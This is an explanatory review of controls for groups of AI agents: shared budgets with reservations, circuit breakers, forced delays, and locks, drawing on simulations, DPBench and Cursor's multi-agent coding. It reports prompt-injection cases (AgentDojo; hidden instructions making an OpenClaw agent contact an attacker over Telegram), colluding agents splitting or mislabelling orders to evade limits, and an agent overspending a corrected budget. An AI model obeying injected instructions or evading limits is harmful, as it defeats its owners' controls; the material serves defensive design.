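Mohammadi's simulation of fifty purchasing agents compares limits on each agent, such as the $50,000 cap per order, with a shared budget meant to keep the whole group within the company's $250,000 tolerance. In calm periods, each agent proposes a purchase with a probability of 0.0005 per step, so a calm run of 1,000 steps would contain about 25 proposed purchases. A price alert raises the probability to 0.05 for fifty steps, which adds about 125 proposals.

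A typical purchase costs about $15,000. On average, the company can recover three quarters of the price of goods it no longer wants, so its exposure is the remaining quarter. With limits only on each agent, every purchase was allowed, and the group exceeded the company's tolerance in all 300 runs.

| Agents | Average exposure with limits on each agent | Average exposure with a shared budget |
|---|---|---|
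| 10 | Within tolerance | About 0.48 times tolerance |
| 50 | 2.4 times tolerance | About 0.48 times tolerance |
| 200 | 9.7 times tolerance | About 0.48 times tolerance |
| 1,000 | 48 times tolerance | About 0.48 times tolerance |

When limits apply to each agent separately, exposure grows almost exactly in proportion to the number of agents, so a thousand agents create about 20 times the exposure of fifty.

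Fixed shares would prevent the overshoot, but each of the fifty agents would get only $5,000. A typical purchase counts as $7,800 under the study's cautious pricing, so no agent could make one, even on days when the other 49 bought nothing. Mohammadi lists fixed shares among the alternatives but reports no result for them.

Another option is a circuit breaker that stops all purchases once recorded losses reach the tolerance. When losses were recorded instantly, exposure ended at 1.03 times the tolerance. When they were recorded fifty steps late, a delay as long as the burst itself, exposure reached 2.2 times the tolerance, hardly better than with no breaker. Losses are hard to record instantly when they depend on how much the company later recovers.

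The study also tested order splitting, in which colluding agents broke a $1.5 million transfer into orders below the cap. Limits on each order let the whole sum through, and exposure rose to 3.9 times tolerance. The shared budget let through $459,000 however finely the agents split the transfer, because the charges for the parts add up to the charge for the whole. But at the study's prices, $459,000 of purchases uses about $239,000 of the $250,000 budget, so the attackers still left almost nothing for the other agents. Limiting each participant to 5% of the budget reduced the amount that got through to $200,000.

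### Reserving before acting

A shared budget stops the overshoot only if agents reserve their share before they act. In Mohammadi's design, this takes five steps.

1. An agent proposes an action. The software that runs the agents identifies the type of action from the tool and the request, so the agent can't choose a cheaper label. If the type is unclear, the software assumes the most expensive one that fits.
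2. The software sets a charge, which is the loss that the action should stay below in 95% of cases. In the simulation this is 52% of the purchase price.
3. In one indivisible operation, the software checks whether the charge fits within the budgets of the agent, its workflow and the company. If it does, the software reserves the amount in all three. If not, it refuses the action.
4. The agent acts.
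5. If the action goes through, the software confirms the reservation as a permanent charge. If the agent cancels, the software releases the money.

Step 3 has to be indivisible because two agents might otherwise check the balance at the same time. Suppose the company has used $240,000 of its budget and two agents each want to make a purchase charged at $7,800. If both check before either pays, both find enough budget left, and together they bring the total to $255,600. With reservations, the first agent's request raises the balance to $247,800, and the software refuses the second agent's request.

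*Agent libOS* (2026), a system for running agents, supports both preliminary checks and reservations. A preliminary check rejects actions that can't fit within the limit but doesn't set anything aside, while a reservation sets aside the maximum the action might use. If the system can't tell afterwards how much an action used, it counts the maximum against the limit.

A parent agent can also give parts of its budget to the agents it starts. *Concordat* (2026) subtracts each child's allowance from the parent's budget, so that nobody can spend the same money twice. An early version accepted negative allowances, which let a parent increase its own budget by assigning one to a child. Splitting the budget means the agents don't need to share a ledger while they work, but the shares are fixed, so one child can run out while another has money left.

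### What the shared budget costs

With a budget equal to the company's tolerance, all ordinary purchases before the price alert went through, but only 14% of those in the burst did. The budget had room for about 32 typical purchases, and the alert produced about 125. Many of the refused purchases may have been good decisions, because the agents had a real reason to buy early. After the burst, ordinary purchases also had to wait until the budget was renewed.

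When the ledger is full, actual exposure is only about 0.48 times the tolerance, because the ledger charges 52 cents per dollar spent while the average loss is 25 cents. Doubling the budget used this margin, but exposure then exceeded the tolerance in up to 33% of runs. Halving the budget still let through 93% of routine purchases.

Other rules can reduce the harm to ordinary work. When one workflow went out of control, a separate limit of 60% of the budget raised the share of work that a neighbouring workflow completed from 48% to 89%. Allowing an authority to approve up to fifty extra actions restored purchases after the burst to 93% and added $75,000 of exposure, which the ledger recorded as approved. Renewing the budget more often also helps ordinary work, but it gives patient attackers more to spend. When attackers spread a campaign over three budget periods, 72% of it got through.

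### Getting the price right

The ledger limits charges, but the company cares about losses. If the software charges half the correct amount, the ledger records 26 cents per dollar, while the average loss is 25 cents. When the ledger is full, actual exposure is therefore close to the tolerance, and it exceeded the tolerance in 32% of runs. Charging four times too much is safer but nearly useless, because the agents completed only 5% of the proposed spending.

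Wrong labels do more damage. When colluding agents could mislabel final transfers as refundable, they moved $1 million, and exposure exceeded the tolerance in 77% of runs. The software therefore has to classify actions itself.

The hardest problem is that the event that triggers a burst of purchases can also reduce how much of the money the company can recover. If fifty agents buy the same goods during a scare, the company may recover far less than usual when it later tries to return or resell them. Mohammadi simulated a burst that lowered the average recovery from 75% to 25%. The average loss was then 75 cents per dollar, but the ledger still recorded a charge of only 52 cents. In 59% of runs, exposure exceeded the tolerance but the ledger showed no problem.

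Raising prices during the burst works only if the software detects the burst almost at once. A delay of five steps still led to an overshoot in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten was no better than not detecting the burst at all. The agents make about 2.5 proposals per step during the burst, which would use up an entire budget in about thirteen steps, and ordinary purchases have already used part of it.

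A cap on the face value of all purchases would avoid most of these estimates but waste more of the budget. When some purchases were refundable and others final, the ledger with separate prices allowed 1.8 times as much spending as a face-value cap. The ratio fell to 1.2 as the types of purchase became more alike.

### An assumed trigger

The simulation contains no language models. The agents buy at random, and Mohammadi chose how much the price alert would raise their demand. A weaker alert or smaller purchases would have produced a smaller overshoot, so we can infer little about any real company from the figure of 2.4. The setup also largely guarantees that the shared budget is safe, because the software is given the correct distribution of losses unless the test deliberately changes it. The simulation shows that permitted actions can add up to a forbidden total and which pricing errors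 matter most, but it can't show how often agents would respond together.

Mohammadi looked for evidence of such responses in 38,452 public records of agents working on two benchmarks. In the first, τ-bench, agents handle customer requests. Across the 165 tasks with at least three attempts, different runs took the same external actions, such as issuing a refund, far more often than chance would predict. This is weak evidence, since agents given the same refund request should act alike.

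The second benchmark, AgentDojo, is more informative. It places malicious instructions in material that agents read while they work on different tasks. For the 35 instructions with at least twenty runs each, an average of 84% of the agents took the same external action, and the lowest figure was 48%. One shared text can therefore produce the same action in agents with different jobs. But the runs were separate tests, so they don't show that agents would act at the same time. These records are not enough to support Mohammadi's conclusion that shared triggers are the common case. Wang and Saxena's market simulation partly fills this gap because it uses decisions by actual models and includes their timing, but its market is artificial.

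### Whether prices leave content alone

The software needs only the type and amount of each action to count its risk against the budget. A log without any text can contain both, so applying the budget is still content-neutral.

Someone has to judge in advance how much each action counts toward the limit. Agents near the limit may be able to place a refundable order but not a final one, so these weights influence what agents do even though the rule forbids neither choice. A company may want to influence its own agents this way, but on a platform with many owners, whoever sets the weights would favour some kinds of business over others.

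Pricing actions by type also works better for money than for information. A payment request includes the amount, but the harm done by an email depends on what it reveals. The software must either charge the same for a greeting as for a leaked customer list, or read the message, in which case the rule is no longer content-neutral. Mohammadi also notes that lost data, downtime and damaged reputations may not fit on the same scale as money.

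### One ledger for several owners

A company can keep one ledger for all its agents. A service can also keep one for its own capacity, because it receives every request for that capacity, regardless of who owns the agent.

A budget can also cover deals with several outside parties if a single party owns it. *From Conversations to Commitments* (2026) describes an airline that has to book 300 rooms across several hotels after a disruption. The airline reserves the price of the first booking, 72,000 dirhams, in its own ledger before it sends its acceptance, and the hotel sets aside the rooms in its own ledger before it confirms. Neither has to reveal its total. If the confirmation doesn't arrive in time, the airline keeps the money reserved, because the hotel may already have confirmed. If it has, releasing the money would let the airline spend it on another hotel while still owing the first.

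In a market, the harmful total combines the trades of many owners, each of whom may want to keep its trades secret. Kohli proposes secure aggregation, which adds up numbers from several parties without revealing any single number. Each investment platform would contribute the sum of its clients' trades, and a supervisor would see only the total, with random noise added to protect individual clients. In the simulation with ten million clients, a trading limit based on this noisy total worked as well as one based on the exact total. With 100,000 clients and the strictest privacy setting, the noise triggered the limit on an additional 23% of days.

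This method measures what the group has already done, but a reservation has to be made before the action. Mohammadi notes that a strict budget across several machines requires them to coordinate before any spending that might exceed it. If they reconcile their records later, they can only report an overshoot after it has happened. *Token Budgets* (2026) outlines a compromise where a central service gives each server a limited part of the budget and can take it back, but leaves building and testing this to future work.

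Even a working ledger shared by several owners would need a rule for dividing the budget. First come, first served favours the fastest agents and lets one owner shut out the rest by reserving everything. Giving owners equal shares avoids this, as long as one owner can't register as several. Someone must also have the power to refuse actions by other owners' agents. An exchange or platform can do this for actions that pass through it, but no one has that power over independent buyers who share only a supplier.

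## Circuit breakers and forced delays

An operator who can't price and approve every action in advance can still watch the group as a whole and intervene when its behaviour becomes dangerous. A circuit breaker intervenes automatically when a measured quantity passes a threshold. A forced delay needs no threshold because it makes every action wait a fixed time before taking effect, which leaves time to stop it.

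### The parts of a circuit breaker

An operator designing a circuit breaker has to choose a quantity to monitor, a threshold, a response and a rule for restarting. The US stock market's breaker tracks how far the S&P 500 has fallen since the previous day's close, as Vereckey explains in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, an article for MIT Sloan. A fall of 7% halts all trading for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% halts it for another 15, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. After the 15-minute halts, trading restarts on a timer, whether or not anyone has found the cause of the fall.

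The quantity that trips a breaker has to reveal trouble early. Recorded losses often appear too late, which is why a breaker that relied on late records hardly helped in Mohammadi's purchasing simulation. Counts of actions are available at once, but a sudden rise can be harmless or even useful. Ross and colleagues simulated markets in which traders running on a single language model gradually replaced noise traders, who buy and sell without regard to value. The larger the model's share of the market, the closer prices stayed to the asset's true value. The agents' agreement helped because they had accurate information, but a breaker that halted trading whenever agents acted alike would still have stopped them.

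A threshold that adapts to recent activity can fail to trigger at all. *Autonomous Topology Mutation* (2026) describes a system that divides an overloaded agent's tools between two new agents when a load score exceeds a threshold three times in a row. In an early version, the threshold was the 95th percentile of all scores so far, so it rose with the load during sustained overload and the system never reacted. The developers now set the threshold from the first twenty readings and freeze it. If the load stayed normal and readings were independent, only about one in 8,000 runs of three readings would cause a false alarm. But a threshold frozen after a quiet start will be too low for ordinary busy periods.

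Several tiers of response let the operator react mildly to a small breach. The operator can then set the first threshold lower than would be sensible if crossing it triggered a full halt.

Restarting is risky because work piles up during a halt. Suppose a service normally receives 100 requests a second and can handle 120. After a ten-minute halt, 60,000 requests are waiting, and the service needs 50 minutes to clear them at the spare rate of 20 a second. If the agents all resume at once and retry when they get no answer, the restart can cause a new overload. Readmitting them in small groups avoids this but makes the halt longer for the agents readmitted last.

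### Proposals for AI agents

*Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) proposes tiered circuit breakers for markets in which agents buy and sell services. The breakers would respond to signs such as a rapid rise in transactions between agents, one group taking an unusual share of a resource, or agents creating new tools at an unusual rate. The mildest response would raise transaction costs or tighten rate limits for particular agents or parts of the market, and the most severe would pause all non-essential activity. Full operation would resume only after someone had classified the anomaly and, if necessary, contained it.

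Reid and colleagues propose similar breakers that would respond when many agents switch sellers together across several marketplaces. They also suggest a mandatory delay between an agent's decision and the resulting market action, citing Hadfield and Koh's *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025). They expect the delay to dampen feedback loops and give providers, regulators and other agents more time to respond. A related proposal, the clearance period, would let a principal cancel a transaction before it becomes final.

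Neither paper tests these proposals. The closest thing to a test is Wang and Saxena's simulated market, which included the trading pause that US exchanges apply to individual large stocks. The pause did not start in any of the 300 runs with a fake headline.

Under the exchange rule, trading in a stock pauses only after its price has stayed for 15 seconds at the edge of a band around its average over the previous five minutes. A steady fall lowers the average too, so a price can drop by 7% over four minutes without leaving a 5% band. A price that plunges and rebounds within seconds doesn't stay at the edge long enough. Either pattern could explain why the pause never started.

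Controls attached to the agents worked better. Without them, the fake headline crashed the market. In a separate test without an attacker, 400 agents that sold when prices fell deepened a crash the size of 2010's, from 9.2% to 17.3%. Both effects disappeared when Wang and Saxena added hard loss limits and a halt that freezes an agent's orders without input from its language model. The result held in 15 variations of the simulation. The halt stops an agent from selling, whereas the stop-loss that caused crashes in the same study makes it sell.

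Wang and Saxena also reviewed 15 trading agents from academic papers. None of the papers described a way to interrupt trading without waiting for the language model. TradingAgents, the most popular system, took over four minutes to make a decision even in its fastest configuration. However, none of the seven systems with public code could place orders, so anyone who connects one to a real market could add a halt at that point.

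### Trading halts in practice

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged, temporarily wiping out roughly $1 trillion, and largely recovered within about half an hour. According to a joint report by the US securities and futures regulators, the crash began when an investment fund started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500. The program aimed to account for 9% of recent trading volume, regardless of price. As fast trading firms passed the contracts back and forth, volume rose and the program sold faster.

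At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, futures prices stabilised and then began to recover. The timing suggests that the pause helped, probably because five seconds is a long time for trading programs and gave buyers a chance to return. But a single event can't show what would have happened without the pause, and many individual shares kept falling after the futures began to recover. The market-wide circuit breaker was never triggered because the market did not fall far enough.

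China introduced a market-wide breaker in January 2016, after a turbulent year. A fall of 5% halted trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% closed the market for the day. The breaker halted trading on two of its first four days. On the second, 7 January, the market closed within half an hour of opening, and the regulator suspended the breaker that evening. The two thresholds were so close that, after the first halt, investors had good reason to sell before the second.

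US exchanges introduced pauses for individual securities after the 2010 crash. On 24 August 2015, when prices fell steeply at the opening, the Securities and Exchange Commission counted 1,278 such pauses in 471 securities. Many of these securities were exchange-traded funds, whose prices normally follow the shares they own because dealers buy whichever is cheaper and sell the other. Dealers can't do this reliably while trading in the fund or some of its shares is paused, so the pauses together disrupted a mechanism that keeps prices in line, even though each pause followed the rules for its own security.

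### The magnet effect

China's experience fits the theory that a circuit breaker can draw prices toward its own threshold, which is known as the magnet effect. In the model in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (Subrahmanyam, 1994), traders who expect a halt may trade earlier, which can make prices more volatile. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models how this can become self-reinforcing.

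Investors who own shares when trading stops cannot sell them until it resumes, whatever news arrives in between. As the market approaches the threshold, this risk makes them less willing to own shares, so they sell, and prices have to fall further to attract buyers. The fall brings the halt closer and gives the remaining investors a stronger reason to sell. In an earlier draft, Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) concluded that the mere presence of a breaker makes the market more likely to reach the threshold.

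To look for this pattern in real trading, Chen and colleagues used transaction records for S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 to measure how far the market was from its next threshold. As the distance shrank, trading volume and volatility rose and large falls became more likely. Volatility also rose faster near the threshold. An advantage of this method is that it doesn't depend on the few days when trading stopped. But a market near its threshold has also fallen a long way, and large falls bring volatility and heavy trading with or without a breaker. The data fit the model but are weaker evidence that the breaker causes the pattern.

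The case for halts is that panics also feed on themselves. In *Circuit breakers and market runs*, Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024) compare these panics to bank runs, because people rush to sell for fear that others will. A halt interrupts the rush, and they describe it as the standard regulatory tool for this purpose, but "ill-understood and understudied". Chen and colleagues also find that a breaker can make investors better or worse off overall, so their model doesn't imply that markets should abolish halts.

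A breaker's design seems to matter more than whether a market has one. Chen told MIT Sloan that thresholds should be wider in markets that normally fluctuate more, as China's does. He would also look for direct signs that a market has stopped functioning. In March 2020, the US breaker halted trading four times in ten days, although Chen saw no obvious dysfunction as prices approached the threshold. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* reaches a similar conclusion using a model in which basing halts on volatility instead of the price level reduces the magnet effect.

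It isn't known whether language-model agents would rush to act before a halt, but they would have the same incentive whenever a halt could leave them with an unfinished purchase or without a resource they need. Reid and colleagues recommend keeping secret what triggers the breakers on shared resources, so that agents can't game them. Secrecy should also weaken the magnet effect, because agents wouldn't know how close a halt was. But agents that experience several halts could work out the threshold, and secrecy would make it harder for honest principals to plan.

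### When delay causes instability

Forced delays have no threshold to rush toward, but they can turn a stable system into an unstable one. Suppose three agents manage the stock in a warehouse, which has 100 pallets too many. At each step, every agent removes half the surplus it sees, or orders half the shortage, without allowing for the other two. Together they correct 1.5 times the error. If x(t) is the surplus at step t and k is the size of the combined correction, then

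x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t), with k = 1.5.

The agents overshoot, but each error is half the size of the last. Now suppose they see the stock as it was one step earlier:

x(t+1) = x(t) − k·x(t−1).

| Step | Surplus with current information | Surplus with information one step old |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | −50 | 100 |
| 2 | 25 | −50 |
| 3 | −12.5 | −200 |
| 4 | 6.25 | −125 |
| 5 | −3.1 | 175 |
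| 6 | 1.6 | 362.5 |

At step 1, the surplus is unchanged because the agents still see the balanced stock from before it appeared. They then keep correcting an error that is already out of date, and the swings grow by a factor of about 1.22 (the square root of 1.5) per step.

With current information, the error dies out if k is between 0 and 2. With information one step old, k has to be below 1, and with information ten steps old, below about 0.15. These limits apply to the group's combined reaction, so adding agents can destabilise a stable system. For example, with a delay of one step, a single agent that corrects half the error is safe, but two such agents keep the stock swinging indefinitely, and three make the swings grow.

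A mandatory delay between decision and action has the same effect as acting on old information. An order that takes effect one step after an agent places it corrects the surplus of one step ago. Delays therefore damp feedback loops, as Reid and colleagues expect, only if the agents react weakly enough or something else prevents them from correcting the same error twice.

One solution is to publish the total of all pending orders. If the agents subtract this total from the surplus before they decide, each error is again half the size of the last, although the first correction arrives one step late. An operator could also make agents act less often instead of delaying their orders. If agents can act only every ten minutes but see the current stock when they do, the error still halves each round.

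A uniform delay doesn't spread out a burst. If 400 sell orders arrive within four minutes and each has to wait an hour, the same burst arrives an hour later. The wait is useful only if someone cancels some of the orders in the meantime. Random delays would spread out the burst, but the orders would still be based on old information.

A delay works best when it gives an overseer time to act without letting the agent's information become outdated. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a purchasing agent negotiates for several days with authority to spend $20,000. Its principal corrects the limit to $10,000, but the agent checked its authority only at the start and agrees to pay more than the new limit. A clearance period would let the principal cancel the purchase. Slowing the negotiation would only give the agent's information more time to become outdated. Reid and colleagues also recommend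 that the agent confirm its authority just before it commits.

A forced delay has to suit whoever acts during it. Software can react within the five seconds that trading stopped in 2010, but a manager who needs 30 seconds to review a purchase can check only 120 an hour. If agents propose a thousand an hour, a longer delay won't help the manager keep up. Either someone has to select which purchases to review, or the agents have to propose fewer.

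### From exchanges to language-model agents

A stock exchange can halt trading because it has a central record of every trade it handles and can refuse the next one. There may be no such record when agents with different owners interact across many services. Reid and colleagues write that no single operator can stop a failure that spreads through shared infrastructure such as model registries, identity providers and large marketplaces. A halt would need several operators to act together, and it is unclear who would have legal protection for the interruption it caused.

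*SoK* (2026), a review of security for agents in commerce, recommends circuit breakers for both a single owner's portfolio and the whole market, because permissions for each agent don't limit the group. It also warns that attackers could use fake news to make many agents act together. An attacker could use the same trick to trip a breaker and stop a rival's agents, and would need only enough false activity to cross the threshold.

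An agent's task is also harder to halt than trading on an exchange. Each trade has either happened or not, so an exchange can stop between trades. An agent may be stopped after booking a flight but before booking the hotel, or after changing only half the files that have to change together. If it holds a lock when it stops, other agents may have to wait. Tasks it has passed to other agents may continue without it. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want overseers to keep track of all delegated work, and call for procedures to resume activity safely when a halt turns out to be unnecessary.

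A safer way to halt agents would be to refuse new tasks and let running ones continue until they can stop without damage, such as after a complete set of file changes. This takes longer, and the running tasks may be causing the problem. An operator could set a short deadline for reaching a safe point and freeze any tasks still running when it passes. When agents resume, they should recheck prices, permissions and the state of shared files, because their conversation history predates the halt.

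Exceptions for essential work are also hard to define. If agents label their own tasks, every principal has a reason to call its tasks essential, but if the operator reads and judges each task, the rule is no longer content-neutral. A list of exempt action types, such as cancelling an order or releasing a lock, avoids both problems and helps agents reach a safe stopping point.

A halt in one place can push activity elsewhere. In Subrahmanyam's model of a main market and a smaller one, traders move to the smaller market even though the breaker halts both. Prices become steadier in the main market and more volatile in the smaller one. An operator who watched only the main market would therefore think the breaker had worked.

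Language-model agents may be able to move elsewhere more easily than traders, because many can connect to new services while they work. Reid and colleagues describe a demonstration by the security company Zenity Labs, in which hidden instructions made an OpenClaw agent add a new chat connection and respond to an attacker's bot over Telegram. An attack caused this, not an attempt to avoid a halt, but the same ability would let an agent continue a paused negotiation elsewhere. A company can close this route for its own agents by restricting them to an approved list of services. A marketplace can't impose such a list on its customers' agents, so its circuit breaker can stop their transactions there but can't keep the rush from continuing elsewhere.

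## Turns, time slots and locks

Rate limits and circuit breakers control how much a group of agents does. But even a few agents that each do very little can block one another if they act in an unlucky order.

### How a deadlock forms

The standard example of deadlock is the dining philosophers problem, which the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra devised in 1965. Five philosophers sit around a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours. A philosopher needs both adjacent forks to eat. If all five pick up their left forks at the same moment and hold them while waiting for the right ones, nobody ever eats, because each right fork is in a neighbour's hand.

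Deadlock requires a circle in which each philosopher waits for the next and the last waits for the first. Two classical methods prevent such a circle from forming.

One way to prevent deadlock is to take resources in a fixed order. The forks are numbered from 1 to 5, and each philosopher must take the lower-numbered of their two forks first. A philosopher who holds one fork can then only be waiting for a fork with a higher number. If the philosophers were all waiting for each other in a circle, the numbers would have to keep rising and still return to where they started, which is impossible.

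The other is to break the symmetry, for example by having one philosopher take the right fork first while the others start with the left. The philosophers can also each pick a side by coin toss, and put the fork down if they can't get the other one, so that sooner or later they will make different choices.

At a round table the two solutions are nearly the same, because numbering the forks makes four philosophers start on one side and the fifth on the other. But a fixed order also works for any other set of resources, such as files that agents must lock in alphabetical order. However, it requires an agent to know in advance what it will need, and a coding agent often discovers mid-task that it has to change another file. If that file comes alphabetically before one it has already locked, the agent must release its lock and start again.

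### A traffic light for selfish agents

An outside signal can also break the symmetry, even between agents that care only about themselves. Suppose two self-driving cars reach a crossing at the same time. The table shows the value of each outcome, first to car A and then to car B.

| | B goes | B waits |
|---|---|---|
| A goes | −10, −10 | 2, 0 |
| A waits | 0, 2 | 0, 0 |

The best outcomes have one car go and the other wait, but the table doesn't determine which car should go. Two copies of the same program with the same information may both go or both wait. If both cars choose at random with the same odds, the only stable choice is for each to go with probability 1/6. In 36 encounters, they then crash once and both wait 25 times on average, and each car's average payoff is zero, no better than if it always waited.

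A traffic light could show green to one car and red to the other, with each car equally likely to get green. A car that sees red expects the other to go, so it would lose 10 by going and nothing by waiting. A car that sees green expects the other to wait, so it gains 2 by going. Neither car can gain by disobeying while the other obeys. The cars never crash, and each gains 1 on average. *Subjectivity and Correlation in Randomized Strategies* (Aumann, 1974) introduced the general idea, called a correlated equilibrium, in which each player does best by following its own signal if the others follow theirs.

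The traffic light only has to give identical agents a reason to act differently from one another, and it can do this without any information about the cars or their destinations. Copies of a language model often fail to find such a reason on their own. A clock can also provide one if a timetable assigns each agent its own time slot, but unused slots are wasted.

Selfish agents obey the light only because a crash would be worse for them than waiting. If car A lost 15 by waiting, perhaps because its passenger needed a hospital, it would run the red light. An agent has even less reason to wait its turn when the harm falls on others. If it draws on a shared quota out of turn, it may lose nothing, so the environment has to refuse the request.

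### Language models at the philosophers' table

*DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested whether language models avoid deadlock without such help. Each philosopher is a separate copy of the same model. At every step it learns which forks it holds and whether its adjacent forks are free. It then chooses to take the left fork, take the right fork, release what it holds or wait. A philosopher with both forks eats and then puts them down automatically. A game ends in deadlock as soon as every philosopher holds exactly one fork.

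The benchmark appeared in February 2026, and a later revision covers five models and a baseline that acts at random. Each condition was run for 20 to 30 games. When five philosophers all acted at once, GPT-5.2 deadlocked in 25% of games, Claude Opus 4.5 in 55%, Grok 4.1 in 70% and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 90%, compared with 13.3% for random play. The difference between GPT-5.2 (5 of 20 games) and random play (4 of 30) is too small to be meaningful, but Gemini deadlocked far more often than random play.

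Random players have an advantage here because they make different choices and sometimes put a fork down for no reason. The models tended to reason alike. In one game with three philosophers, each GPT-5.2 agent decided to take its right fork first, and all three mentioned the value of a consistent order. Their plan resembles the classical solution, but that solution works only if the order ranks the forks themselves. "Right first" picks a different fork for each philosopher, and the prompt didn't number the forks.

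When the philosophers took turns and could see what the others had done, four of the six kinds of player, including GPT-5.2, never deadlocked. Grok still deadlocked in 25% of games and Claude in 60%. Claude's philosophers stalled by waiting. Taking turns doesn't help if each philosopher picks up one fork on its turn and then waits for the other.

Part of the improvement under turn-taking may come from shorter games. According to the paper's appendix, a timestep is one decision by one philosopher when they take turns, but one decision by every philosopher when they act at once. Games last at most 30 timesteps, so five philosophers get at most six decisions each in turn-taking games and thirty each in simultaneous ones. GPT-5.2's deadlocks in simultaneous games came after 11.8 timesteps on average, when each philosopher had made about twice as many decisions as a turn-taking game allows.

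The result for three philosophers is more convincing. When the philosophers took turns, ten each, GPT-5.2 never deadlocked. When they all acted at the same time, it deadlocked in 95% of games, after an average of 7.9 timesteps.

The definition also affects how meals are counted. GPT-5.2 produced 0.446 meals per timestep when the philosophers acted at once and 0.115 when they took turns. Per decision, however, the figures are 0.089 and 0.115, so turn-taking produced more meals per call to the model. It is still slower in real time, because five simultaneous calls take about as long as one.

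Meals per timestep can also hide deadlocks, because it excludes the time remaining when a game ends early. When neighbours could message each other, Claude scored 0.554, the highest of any model in the February version, although it deadlocked in 60% of games.

### Messages, larger groups and newer models

In the February version, each philosopher could send its neighbours a short message with every action. With messages, GPT-5.2's deadlock rate in simultaneous games with five philosophers rose from 25% to 65%, while the rates for Claude and Grok changed little. The messages arrived one timestep late, after the sender had already acted, and GPT-5.2's philosophers did what they had announced only 29% of the time.

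In the revised version, one round of messages made no difference to Gemini 2.5 Flash, but three rounds eliminated its deadlocks. This is probably because the agents can all announce the same plan in the first round and need later rounds to notice the clash and change it. The extra rounds add messages and delay every action.

The revision also found less deadlock among ten philosophers than among five, but this doesn't show that larger groups coordinate better. The benchmark counts a deadlock only when everyone holds one fork, which becomes less likely as the group grows. If each philosopher starts with the right fork 90% of the time and the left fork otherwise, regardless of group size, all of them start on the same side in 73% of games with three philosophers, 59% with five and 35% with ten. A game in which one philosopher eats while nine wait also counts as free of deadlock.

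*Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026) tested newer models in June. Five philosophers took turns for five rounds, in an order that changed every round. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of games, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. The rules and prompts differ from those of *DPBench*, so these rates don't show that GPT-5.4 is worse than GPT-5.2. This time the prompt warned about deadlock and the forks were numbered, so deadlock would have been impossible if every philosopher had taken its lower-numbered fork first.

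The June study also counted meals. Each meal took three turns, so no philosopher could eat more than once in a game. Claude did best, with its five philosophers eating a total of about 2.6 meals per game. Mistral-Small 24B deadlocked in only 17% of its 30 games, but none of its philosophers ever ate.

Training is not a ready solution either. Hasan and BusiReddyGari fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-14B, with a reward that gave most weight to avoiding deadlock. The model then deadlocked in 90% of games, up from 87%. This was a single training run, and a reward that required meals might work better. Stronger models have appeared since these tests, but an operator can impose a safe order with a few lines of code, so there is little reason to rely on the agents to find one.

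### Twenty coding agents and one lock

Cursor, a company that makes a coding tool, ran into similar problems when it gave many agents one software project. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (January 2026) describes an early design in which all agents had equal status and coordinated through a shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and updated its status. A lock on the file was meant to stop two agents from claiming the same task.

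The agents held the lock too long or never released it. Some failed while holding it, some tried to acquire a lock they already had, and others changed the file without locking it. Twenty agents did the work of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting. In a fuller account, *Towards self-driving codebases*, Lin puts the figure at one to three and adds that more prompting didn't help.

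Long holds limit how much work a group can do, because only one agent can hold the lock at a time. If each agent needs the lock for a share s of its working time, the group can't do more than the work of 1/s agents. For example, if each agent spends one minute working with the lock for every one and a half minutes without it, s is 0.4, and no number of agents can do more than the work of 2.5. If each agent needed the lock for only 1% of its working time, the limit would be the work of 100 agents. Language-model agents make this worse if they acquire a lock before deciding what to do, since they then hold it while they think.

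### Leases and conditional writes

A lease is a lock that expires unless its holder renews it. If an agent crashes or forgets to release the lock, the others wait only until the lease runs out. Lin doesn't mention trying leases. They would have addressed both of these problems at Cursor, but would not have helped with agents that needed the file for a long time or ignored the lock.

A lease can also expire while its holder is still working. Suppose agent A gets a 60-second lease and then spends 90 seconds on a call to its language model. The lease expires, and agent B acquires the next one and changes the file. When A's call finishes, A may act as if it still held the lock and overwrite B's change. The system can prevent this by giving each new lease a higher number and rejecting any write that carries a lower number than the latest lease. A shorter lease frees the file sooner after a crash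 but is more likely to expire before its holder finishes.

Cursor instead tried optimistic concurrency control, which uses no locks. Every agent can read the file, but a write fails if the file has changed since the agent last read it. For example, two agents read version 7 and both choose the same task. The first records its claim, which creates version 8. The second agent's write fails because it was based on version 7, so that agent reads the file again, sees the claim and chooses another task.

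Under this rule, no agent can forget to release a lock, and a crashed agent doesn't block the others. The agents can't deadlock over the file either, because none of them holds it while waiting for something else. Lin found the approach simpler and more robust than locking.

Agents must repeat work when a conditional write fails. Suppose nineteen other agents each update the file once every ten minutes, at random times. An agent that takes one second between reading and writing succeeds about 97% of the time, but one that takes thirty seconds succeeds only 39% of the time. Conditional writes therefore suit quick steps, such as claiming a task, better than long edits, where a failed write can waste many minutes of paid work.

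### Why Cursor moved to planners and workers

The conditional writes reduced overhead, but Lin reports that the agents remained confused. They also avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so they worked for long periods without making progress. A rule about who may write next doesn't make any agent responsible for the hard parts of a project.

Cursor therefore separated the roles. In the final design, planners divide the project into tasks and can start more planners for parts of it. Each worker takes one task, works on its own copy of the code and reports back when it finishes, without communicating with other workers. Hundreds of agents built a web browser this way in about a week, and the system peaked at around 1,000 commits (saved sets of code changes) an hour. In a blog post with the same title as Lin's, *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Willison (2026) reports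 compiling and running the browser. Pages were legible and looked mostly correct, with some obvious display faults.

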